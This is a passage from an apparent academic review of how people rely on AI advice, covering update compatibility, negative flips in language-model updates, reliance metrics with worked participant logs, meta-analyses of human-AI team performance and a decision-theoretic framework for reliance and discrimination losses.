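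*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) applies the concern to medicine, where a doctor could enter the same information before and after an AI update and receive different diagnoses. It warns that patients could be at risk while doctors adjust. The paper relies on the CAJA result and extends it reasonably, but it adds no separate evidence of how doctors respond.

People may also fail to look for new errors because they assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and most groups then chose between its old and updated versions. Their choices were more accurate when they saw the two versions side by side on a board where their scores differed most. The demonstrations were particularly useful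 when the update had made the agent worse. But choosing such a board requires a reliable way to score both versions, which a developer may not have outside a game.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility relative to either one person's mental model or the old classifier. An update is locally compatible if the new classifier, h₂, is right in every case where the old one, h₁, was right and the person trusted it. It is globally compatible if h₂ is right in every case where h₁ was right, whether or not anyone trusted it. Global compatibility is stricter, but developers can check it without knowing what each user believes.

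Few updates meet either standard completely, so the researchers use a compatibility score:

C(h₁, h₂) = number of cases both classifiers get right / number of cases h₁ gets right.

Suppose the old classifier is right about 80 patients in 100, and the new one is right about 72 of those 80. The score is then 0.90. If the new classifier is also right about 15 of the other 20 patients, its overall accuracy rises to 87%, but a doctor who had learned to trust the old classifier on the 80 patients would still face eight new mistakes.

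The researchers trained an old version of a classifier on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000, using data on re-offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They repeated this 500 times with each of two types of model. The average score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest was for logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, predicting deaths in hospital.

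This figure limits how accurate the new model can be. If the old model's accuracy is A, the new model can be right about at most 0.4A + (1 − A) of all cases, even if it corrects every old mistake. It can match the old model's accuracy only if A is no more than about 62.5%, so this isn't a case of an accurate model being replaced by an even more accurate one. A neural network trained on the same hospital data had a score of 0.76. The paper reports that the new model ranked patients by risk better than the old one (the area under the ROC curve was 0.77, up from 0.68), but this doesn't mean that it made more correct yes-or-no predictions.

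Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a training method that penalises new errors. The classifier minimises

L + λ_c · 1(h₁(x) = y) · L,

where L is the ordinary log loss. In effect, each case that the old classifier got right counts 1 + λ_c times. With λ_c = 2, poor predictions on those cases count three times as much as on the others. In the workshop paper's tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility came at a clear cost.

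The same problem affects large language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) count "negative flips", questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate divides this count by the number of questions the old model answered correctly, so it equals 1 − C. In one example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while its successor chose the howler monkey.

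On one set of programming problems, each of five updated models failed on between 10 and 17 problems that the old model had solved. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, so the compatibility score was at most 0.92. These were small open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, run without an extended reasoning stage, so larger systems may have different rates. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that could be used to send risky questions back to the old model, but no single sign worked best across all tasks and updates.

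The flip rate can overstate the damage to a team, because a flip matters only if the person would have followed the old answer and also follows the new one. But it also misses changes that a user might notice. *MUSCLE* (2024) argues that a language model that can't give a better answer after an update should at least behave consistently. If an update replaces one wrong answer with another, the compatibility score stays the same, although a user who had learned to recognise the old mistake may not recognise the new one.

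### Learning with little or no feedback

People who never see the correct answer can still judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. This is reasonable if they are usually right. Suppose a person is right in 90% of the cases where they feel confident, and their errors are independent of the AI's. They will agree with an 80% accurate AI on 74% of those cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and with a 60% accurate AI on 58%. If the person is right only half the time, they will agree with either AI on 50% of the cases and learn nothing from the agreement rate.

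In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people use agreement in this way. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. They chose the first 20 cases from those that people in an earlier study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. Each group got a model that agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were right 70% of the time, but participants received no feedback on accuracy.

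Everyone then saw the same model predictions on ten more difficult cases. People whose model had always agreed with the majority were more likely to change their answers to match it than people whose model had agreed 40% of the time. This happened whether the model was right or wrong. They also rated their model as more accurate, although the models were equally accurate.

The majority was wrong on six of the first 20 cases. The model with full agreement repeated all six mistakes. The model with 40% agreement was right on all six but wrong on six others where the majority was right. Although this model could have corrected the most majority errors, participants who had it later relied on their model less.

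In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the final ten. People then relied on the model more when its accuracy was higher, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a significant effect. Knowing the accuracy corrected the misleading impression left by that agreement, but participants could not tell from it which predictions to reject.

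People may learn little from repeated use without feedback. Kovach and colleagues gave no feedback in their experiment on judging ages from photographs, and found no overall sign of learning across rounds. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in another version of their five-discussion experiment, randomly assigning students to see the correct answers or not. In this version, the fifth discussion was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

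| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two assistants was not significant. With feedback, students were much better at resisting the assistant that had always been wrong. But two-thirds of those whose assistant had always been right gave up a correct answer the first time the assistant was wrong. They had learned from feedback that it was reliable, but they could not learn from four correct answers where it would fail.

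## Counting reliance and scoring the team

The log of an answer-first experiment has four entries for each round: the person's first answer y^H, the AI's answer y^AI, the final decision u and the correct answer y. Researchers sort the rounds into groups and count the rounds in each group to measure how much a participant relied on the AI and how well the team did. Studies differ in which rounds they count, and this choice can change the conclusion.

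### One participant's log

Suppose Participant A answers 100 yes-or-no questions. After each first answer she sees the AI's answer and may change her own.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

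Participant A's first answers were right in 65 rounds, the AI's answers in 75, and her final answers in 73. Her first answer differed from the AI's in 40 rounds. Since there were only two possible answers, one of them had to be right in each of those rounds. The AI was right in 25 and Participant A in 15.

| Measure | What it counts | Participant A |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all rounds | 80/100 = 80% |
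| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | 20/40 = 50% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of disagreements where the AI was wrong | 6/15 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | Right suggestions rejected, out of disagreements where the AI was right | 11/25 = 44% |
| Relative AI reliance | Right suggestions accepted, out of disagreements where the AI was right | 14/25 = 56% |
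| Relative self-reliance | Wrong suggestions rejected, out of disagreements where the AI was wrong | 9/15 = 60% |

The definitions of switch rate, over-reliance and under-reliance follow *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). The last two measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). In a yes-or-no task, relative AI reliance is 100% minus under-reliance, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus over-reliance, so the last four rows contain only two independent measures.

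All the measures except the agreement rate leave out the 60 rounds in which Participant A and the AI agreed from the start, because reliance is hard to observe there.

### Better than alone, worse than the AI

The final score follows from the two relative measures. If nobody changes an answer that the AI has confirmed,

final score = N_both + RAIR · N_AI + RSR · N_H,

where RAIR is relative AI reliance, RSR is relative self-reliance, and the three N's are the numbers of rounds in which both parties, only the AI and only the human were right at first. For Participant A this is 50 + 0.56 × 25 + 0.60 × 15 = 73.

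She gained 14 rounds over her first answers by accepting right suggestions and lost six by accepting wrong ones, so the advice raised her score by eight. She still scored two below the AI, because she gained nine rounds by rejecting wrong suggestions but lost 11 by rejecting right ones. To reach complementary performance, she would have had to reject more wrong suggestions than right ones.

Most of her improvement did not require good judgement about the advice. If she had picked her 20 switches at random from the 40 disagreements, on average 12.5 would have been right and 7.5 wrong, for a score of 70. Five of the eight extra points therefore came from switching to a more accurate partner, and three from choosing when to switch. She would have scored 90 if she had chosen correctly every time. Steyvers and Kumar attribute this kind of failure to poor reliance decisions, although we can't tell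 from the log whether anything in the cases would have helped her choose.

### Agreement that the advice did not cause

Participant A agreed with the AI in 80 of 100 rounds, but she switched to its answer in only 20 of those. In the other 60, she had already given the same answer, so her 80% agreement rate makes her look more dependent on the AI than she was. Without her first answers, a researcher couldn't tell the two kinds of round apart.

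Even the switch rate can overstate the AI's influence, because some people change their minds when asked a second time. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how many do. But leaving out rounds where the person and the AI initially agreed can hide an effect of the advice. In ten rounds, the AI gave the same wrong answer as Participant A, which may have stopped her from checking hers again.

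Including those ten rounds or leaving them out greatly changes the over-reliance rate. Researchers have used at least three denominators, which give very different rates for the same log.

| Rounds in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the AI was wrong (over-reliance) or right (under-reliance) | 6/15 = 40% | 11/25 = 44% |
| All disagreements | 6/40 = 15% | 11/40 = 28% |
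| All rounds where the AI was wrong (over-reliance) or right (under-reliance) | 16/25 = 64% | 11/75 = 15% |

Participant A's main problem is rejecting good advice under the second method, which Raees and Papangelis give in the appendix to their review. Under the third method, which counts shared mistakes as over-reliance, the main problem is accepting bad advice. Over-reliance rates from two papers may have different denominators, so readers need to check these before comparing the rates.

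### Small counts

Participant A answered 100 questions, but only 15 rounds count toward her over-reliance rate, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 20% to 64%. She accepted 56% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, but these rates are too uncertain to rule out that she switched at random.

Most experiments collect fewer rounds from each person. Srinivasan and Thomason gave each participant 30 questions. On their science questions, which had two options, unaided people answered 67% correctly and one version of the AI answered 71% correctly. The researchers generated the AI's mistakes at random, so a typical participant would have faced only about six rounds in which they were right and the AI was wrong. With six such rounds, one different decision changes a person's over-reliance rate by 17 percentage points, and with none, the rate is undefined.

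Combining many participants helps, but the estimates can still be imprecise. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features of the case, by between 0.3% and 32.9% (99% interval). The benefit could therefore have been negligible or very large. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6% (95% interval). People may simply have followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

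### Following more advice or choosing better

A person who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones will accept both at the same rate. Their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance then add up to 100%, whether they switch always, never or half the time. Participant A's add up to 116%, so she did slightly better than such a person. Either measure alone would be misleading, since someone who accepts every suggestion scores 100% on relative AI reliance.

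Schemmer and colleagues used the two measures to test explanations. Their 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

| | No highlighting | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
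| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants without highlighting rejected 71.9% of wrong suggestions, but they also rejected 70.4% of right ones. They rejected most suggestions whether right or wrong, so the 71.9% doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that they were good at recognising wrong advice.

With highlighting, people accepted 38.9% of correct suggestions and 30.6% of wrong ones. Relative self-reliance did not fall significantly, so Schemmer and colleagues argue that people had not simply followed the AI more often. But the reported test statistics imply that relative self-reliance could have fallen by as much as 10 points, about the size of the estimated rise in relative AI reliance. Highlighting may have helped people choose which suggestions to accept, but a larger experiment would be needed to show this.

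Some studies report a single "appropriate reliance" score, the share of rounds in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, this score rises when people follow advice more often, whether or not it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined suggestion and by 3.8 when it gave separate suggestions for different types of input. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

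Final accuracy can also hide how people used the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical groups who work with an AI that is right 70% of the time. Both reach 60% accuracy. One group agrees with the AI in 30% of cases, and the AI is right in all of them. The other agrees in 90% of cases, but the AI is right in all of the 10% it overrides. The first group needs to accept more advice, while the second needs to override the AI when it is wrong instead of when it is right.

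Schoeffer and colleagues also worked out which final scores are possible at a given agreement rate in a yes-or-no task. A team can beat an AI with accuracy A only if the person agrees with it in more than 2A − 100% of cases. That threshold is 50% for Participant A's AI, which is right 75% of the time, and 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time. They call an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy over-reliance, because some of the accepted answers must then be wrong. By that standard Participant A over-relied by agreeing 80% of the time, yet she would have scored two points more by agreeing every time.

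### The effect of the AI's accuracy

With the same reliance rates, advice can help or harm, depending on how often the AI is right when it and the participant disagree. Suppose Participant A still has a relative AI reliance of 56%, a relative self-reliance of 60%, and 40 disagreements with the AI.

| Disagreements where the AI is right | Person alone | AI alone | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 55 | 85 | 72.6 |
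| 25 | 65 | 75 | 73.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 73.6 |

The advice adds almost 18 points in the first row and subtracts more than six in the last. The example shows why a reliance rate can't be carried over from one AI to another, although real people would probably adjust their reliance if they noticed how accurate the AI was.

The choice of cases matters for the same reason. The hotel-review AI was correct on 86% of reviews, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the experiment's 16 reviews so that it was correct on half of them. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored only 50%, so the small change in accuracy is weak evidence of how useful the AI would be at its normal accuracy.

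### Weight of advice

Numerical answers need a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards the AI. The usual one is the weight of advice:

|u − y^H| / |y^AI − y^H|.

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for four days, the AI predicts ten, and the doctor settles on seven. The doctor has moved three of the six days toward the AI's prediction, so the weight of advice is 3/6, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 usually means they adopted it. The formula printed in Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts this fraction, so it would divide by zero whenever someone ignored the advice.

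The measure ignores direction, so the weight would also be 0.5 if the doctor had moved from four days to one, away from the AI's prediction. The measure is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. A one-day change counts as 0.17 if the doctor started at four days but as 1 if the doctor started at nine. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants copied the AI and half ignored it.

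Weight of advice also doesn't depend on the correct answer. If the patient stays five days, the doctor's revision from four days to seven increased the error from one day to two. Researchers therefore also need to report the change in error.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

The April 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis shows how little agreement there is on these measures. From 729 search results, they selected 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. They found three competing views of what the term means:

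- **Traditional** (10 studies): people should end up following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, whatever they thought at first.
- **Appropriateness** (10 studies): only initial disagreements count, as in Schemmer and colleagues' two measures.
- **Dominance** (2 studies): the question is whether the AI's influence on the person's decisions was beneficial or harmful, and initial agreements count too.

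The ten rounds in which Participant A and the AI made the same mistake count as over-reliance in the traditional view, as irrelevant in the appropriateness view and as "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view.

Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI. Twenty used novices, mostly online workers, and about half of the 22 acknowledged this as a limitation. Reliance rates among novices may not apply to doctors or loan officers, who know more about the task and have more to lose.

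Effects on reliance were mixed in the review, with seven positive results, five negative and six with no clear effect. Making people think before accepting advice and giving them a second opinion tended to help, while explanations based on examples or on features of the case had no clear effect. The negative results include the effects of harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, neither of which is a way to improve reliance. The studies also measured success in different ways, so the counts are a rough guide at best.

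### Do teams beat their better member?

Most experiments report average scores, which researchers can compare even when the reliance measures differ. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

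On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Participant A's results show the same pattern. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score 2.3 points below its better member, close to her shortfall of two points.

The effect against the better member varied by type of task, averaging −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and their average was not clearly above zero (interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two averages was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let a person supply the idea and the AI fill in routine parts,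 whereas in most decision tasks both produce a complete answer to the same question.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Teams beat both members when the person was stronger (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%.

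Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Comparing each team with its better member may explain part of the difference between teams with a stronger human and teams with a stronger AI. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. If a person ignores all advice, the team matches its better member when the person is stronger, but falls short by the full gap between them when the AI is stronger. This can't explain why teams with a stronger human outperformed that human, so some of those people must have used the advice selectively.

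The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had 30 rounds, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only ten papers included feedback. On average, teams in those papers scored slightly above their better member (g = 0.12) and teams in the other papers scored below theirs (g = −0.17), but the interval for the difference just included zero.

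The contrast was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). However, only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, so the re-analysis is a good reason to run a randomized experiment but doesn't replace one.

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers AI systems from before the spread of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As in the earlier analysis, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That shortfall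 shrank to −0.20 when the researchers removed eight unusual experiments. The intervals from 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the two analyses don't show that teams have become worse at combining their strengths.

Teams did better, compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, when the two handled different parts of a task. People improved more over their unaided scores when the AI gave explanations, but they could have done so just by more often following an AI that was better at the task than they were. Both findings are exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

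Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

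## Comparing participants with a rational decision-maker

Participant A seems to have relied on the AI too little, because she would have scored two points more by following it in every round. The counts by case can give the impression that she relied on it too much, because she ended up with 16 of the AI's wrong answers and rejected only 11 of its right ones.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published studies, where teams performed worse than the AI but researchers mostly blamed people for accepting wrong advice. They argue that the by-case definition mixes two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right, or they may fail to recognise the cases where it is more likely to be right than they are. Telling people the AI's accuracy may solve the first problem but not the second.

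Counting mistakes case by case also treats them all alike. Suppose a doctor overrides a classifier that turns out to be right. The decision was almost a toss-up if the classifier had a 51% chance of being right and the doctor 49%, but it was a bad decision if the chances were 95% and 5%. Either way, it counts as one rejected correct suggestion, so Guo and colleagues instead measure how many points a person can expect to lose.

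### The baseline and the benchmark

The framework adapts the five-part decision problem so that the only choice is between two existing answers, the person's own first answer y^H and the AI's answer y^AI. An imaginary ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and knows how often each party is right about cases of that kind. Three definitions follow, where v stands for everything the ideal decision-maker sees:

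- **Reliance level.** The share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI: γ = P(u = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H).
- **Rational baseline.** The expected score from always following the better party: max{E[r(y^H, y)], E[r(y^AI, y)]}.
- **Rational benchmark.** The expected score from choosing the better answer for each case, given v: E[max{E[r(y^H, y) | v], E[r(y^AI, y) | v]}].

The reliance level is the switch rate from Participant A's log. A team that scores above the baseline achieves complementary performance. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most a team can expect to gain by choosing between the two answers. Real people don't reason like the ideal decision-maker, but *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) argues that such a standard is a useful point of comparison.

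Suppose Participant A's AI also reports its confidence, which is high in half of the 40 disagreements and low in the other half.

| Type of round | Rounds | Participant A right at first | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Disagreement, high confidence | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Disagreement, low confidence | 20 | 13 | 7 |

The baseline is the AI's score of 75. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI when its confidence is high and keeps Participant A's answer when the AI's confidence is low, so the benchmark is 50 + 18 + 13 = 81. The ideal reliance level is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

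Participant A would have scored 90 by choosing correctly every time. The benchmark is nine points lower because confidence doesn't show which two high-confidence suggestions are wrong or which seven low-confidence ones are right.

The ideal decision-maker also agrees with the AI in 80 of the 100 rounds. The AI is right in only 75, so this counts as over-reliance by the standard of Schoeffer and colleagues.

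### Dividing the loss in two

To separate following the AI at the wrong rate from following it in the wrong cases, Guo and colleagues add a mis-reliant benchmark. This is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participant did. To calculate it, the researcher ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's. The imaginary decision-maker then follows the AI from the top of the list until they reach the participant's reliance level. The two losses are:

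reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

For Participant A's AI, the best expected score changes with the reliance level as follows.

| Reliance level | Best expected score | Points lost because of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 16 |
| 25% | 73 | 8 |
| 50% | 81 | 0 |
| 75% | 78 | 3 |
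| 100% | 75 | 6 |

Participant A loses more points here by following the AI too seldom than by following it too often. Rejecting a high-confidence suggestion lowers her expected score by 0.8 points, because the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 10%. Accepting a low-confidence suggestion lowers it by only 0.3 points, because the AI is right 35% of the time and she is right 65%. Reliance levels of 25% and 75% are equally far from the ideal, but she loses eight points at 25% and three at 75%.

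Participant A followed the AI in half of the disagreements, which is the ideal rate, so she has no reliance loss. The eight points between her score of 73 and the benchmark are therefore all discrimination loss. Dividing that loss by the six points between the baseline and the benchmark gives 8/6, or 133%, which is above 100% because she scored below the baseline.

Her score is about what we would expect if she had followed 13 of the high-confidence suggestions and seven of the low-confidence ones. She needs to pay more attention to the AI's confidence, since advising her to trust all its suggestions more, or all of them less, would not solve her problem.

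### Participant B

Participant B gives the same first answers and works with the same AI, but he switches to its answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The AI is right in 21 of those. He keeps his first answer in the other ten and is right in six of them, so he scores 50 + 21 + 6 = 77.

Someone with his reliance level of 75% would do best to accept all 20 high-confidence suggestions and ten of the low-confidence ones. The expected score is then 50 + 18 + 3.5 + 6.5 = 78. In the low-confidence disagreements, the AI is expected to be right on 3.5 of the ten suggestions accepted, and he is expected to be right on 6.5 of the ten rejected.

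| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 50% | 75% |
| Actual score | 73 | 77 |
| Best expected score at that level | 81 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 0 points (0%) | 3 points (50%) |
| Discrimination loss | 8 points (133%) | 1 point (17%) |

Participant B over-relied on the AI by both definitions. His reliance level was above the ideal, and he accepted nine of the 15 wrong suggestions (60%), compared with Participant A's six (40%). He still scored four points more than Participant A and outscored the AI. He lost only 0.3 points on average from each of his ten extra switches, while Participant A lost much more by rejecting suggestions that were very likely to be right.

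Part of this difference in discrimination loss comes from the reliance levels. The more often people follow the AI, the less it matters in which cases they do so, and someone who always follows it has no discrimination loss, however little they understand. Accepting suggestions at random would lose 11 points at Participant A's reliance level but only 5.5 at Participant B's.

Participant B still chose better, since he lost one of those 5.5 points and she lost eight of the 11. His discrimination (d′), the signal detection measure that Berger and colleagues use, is also better, at about 0.7 compared with 0.4 for her.

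A single log isn't enough to draw fine distinctions, though. Even if Participant B had followed the best policy for his reliance level, his score would typically have varied by about two points, depending on which low-confidence suggestions he happened to accept, so his one lost point may be bad luck. Guo and colleagues calculate the losses over all participants and resample the data repeatedly to estimate how uncertain those losses are.

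### Hotel reviews and an AI that was hard to improve on

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. One, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other Mechanical Turk workers had written the fakes. A simple classifier that used the words in each review labeled 87% of the test reviews correctly.

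The main experiment had nine versions, with 80 different workers in each. Each worker judged 20 reviews and earned five cents per review, plus two cents for each correct answer. Five versions showed the classifier's answer. The table gives the results for four of those and for workers without help.

| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
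| AI's answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting seems to have helped mostly by making workers follow the AI more often. Workers who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who agreed with it that often, but picked at random which reviews to agree on, would have scored 71.2%, close to the workers' 72.5%. Highlighting random words also made people follow the AI more often than showing its answer alone did.

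Guo and colleagues found that workers relied on the AI too rarely to match its accuracy. Even an ideal decision-maker who followed the AI only that often would have scored below 87%. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Unaided workers were right about half the time, so their answers contained little information about when the AI was wrong.

The experiment was therefore poorly suited to studying complementary performance, as Guo and colleagues conclude. It could still show how different displays affected workers' accuracy and their willingness to follow the AI.

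The small gap between the baseline and the benchmark also makes percentage losses hard to interpret. If the gap is two points, a participant who scores 14 points below the benchmark has a total loss of 700%. Losses in points are then more informative.

The reanalysis also compared the accuracy statement against highlighting. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped workers tell whether they or the AI would do better on a given review. This is possible, but the statement was the same for every review, so it could not by itself identify the AI's mistakes. Accuracy in the two conditions also differed by only 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points if we treat the judgements as independent.

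### The explanation experiment

In the explanation experiment *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues made complementary performance easier to achieve by choosing cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In a pilot study, unaided people answered 67% of the LSAT questions correctly.

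Each version of a task had about 100 participants. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer, or of its top two answers. In an adaptive version, the explanation of the second answer appeared only when the AI's confidence was low. The explanations for the reviews highlighted words or phrases. Those for the LSAT questions were short arguments written by a researcher, because no automated method produced reasonable ones.

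Participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and the pay encouraged them to improve on the AI. In the review tasks, they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. They could not earn either bonus by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

Teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in every task. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve team accuracy. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that they made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's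 preferred answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT task and found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, consistent with the original diagnosis of over-reliance. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark, so following the AI too often accounted for little of the loss in performance. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

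These results suggest that an explanation should help people recognise the questions the AI is likely to get wrong. Reducing their trust in the AI on every question would recover few of the lost points. Guo and colleagues propose explaining how the AI's answers relate to the correct ones, since common explanation methods describe only how the AI reached its answer.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) measures how much the teams could have improved by comparing them with perfect selection, which takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and an unaided person's answer otherwise. The last column gives the teams' gain over the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, as a share of the gain possible with perfect selection.

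| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Perfect selection | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 38% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 36% |
| LSAT | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% | 21% |

Teams scored 24.7 points higher than unaided people on the LSAT questions that the AI answered correctly, and 14.2 points lower on those it got wrong. Across the three tasks, teams did worse than unaided people on all 23 items that the AI got wrong.

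Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether complementary performance would hold for other questions of the same kind. It did for both sets of reviews, but on the LSAT the estimated advantage over the better party was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The AI got only seven of the 20 LSAT questions wrong, so a different selection could have changed the result. The split into reliance loss and discrimination loss is calculated from the same small number of questions.

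### When every case is unique

The 100-round example has 20 disagreements involving a high-confidence suggestion, so the ideal decision-maker can learn how reliable such suggestions are. Individual hotel reviews and exam questions don't repeat like this. If a calculation treats each text as its own kind of case, the data show only whether the AI was right about that text, so the ideal decision-maker in effect has the answer key. In Participant A's log, this would raise the benchmark from 81 to 90.

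Guo and colleagues use this hindsight score as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker see only which group a case belongs to. Hiding detail can't raise the expected score of someone who uses information perfectly, so the true benchmark should be at least this high. With too many groups, the calculation starts to fit noise in the data, so they choose the number of groups by checking the results on held-out data.

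The choice between the bounds can change the diagnosis. In the example, grouping by confidence gives the lower figures and hindsight the higher ones.

| | Grouped by confidence | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 81 | 90 |
| Ideal reliance level | 50% | 62.5% |
| Participant A: points lost to rate / choice of cases | 0 / 8 | 5 / 12 |
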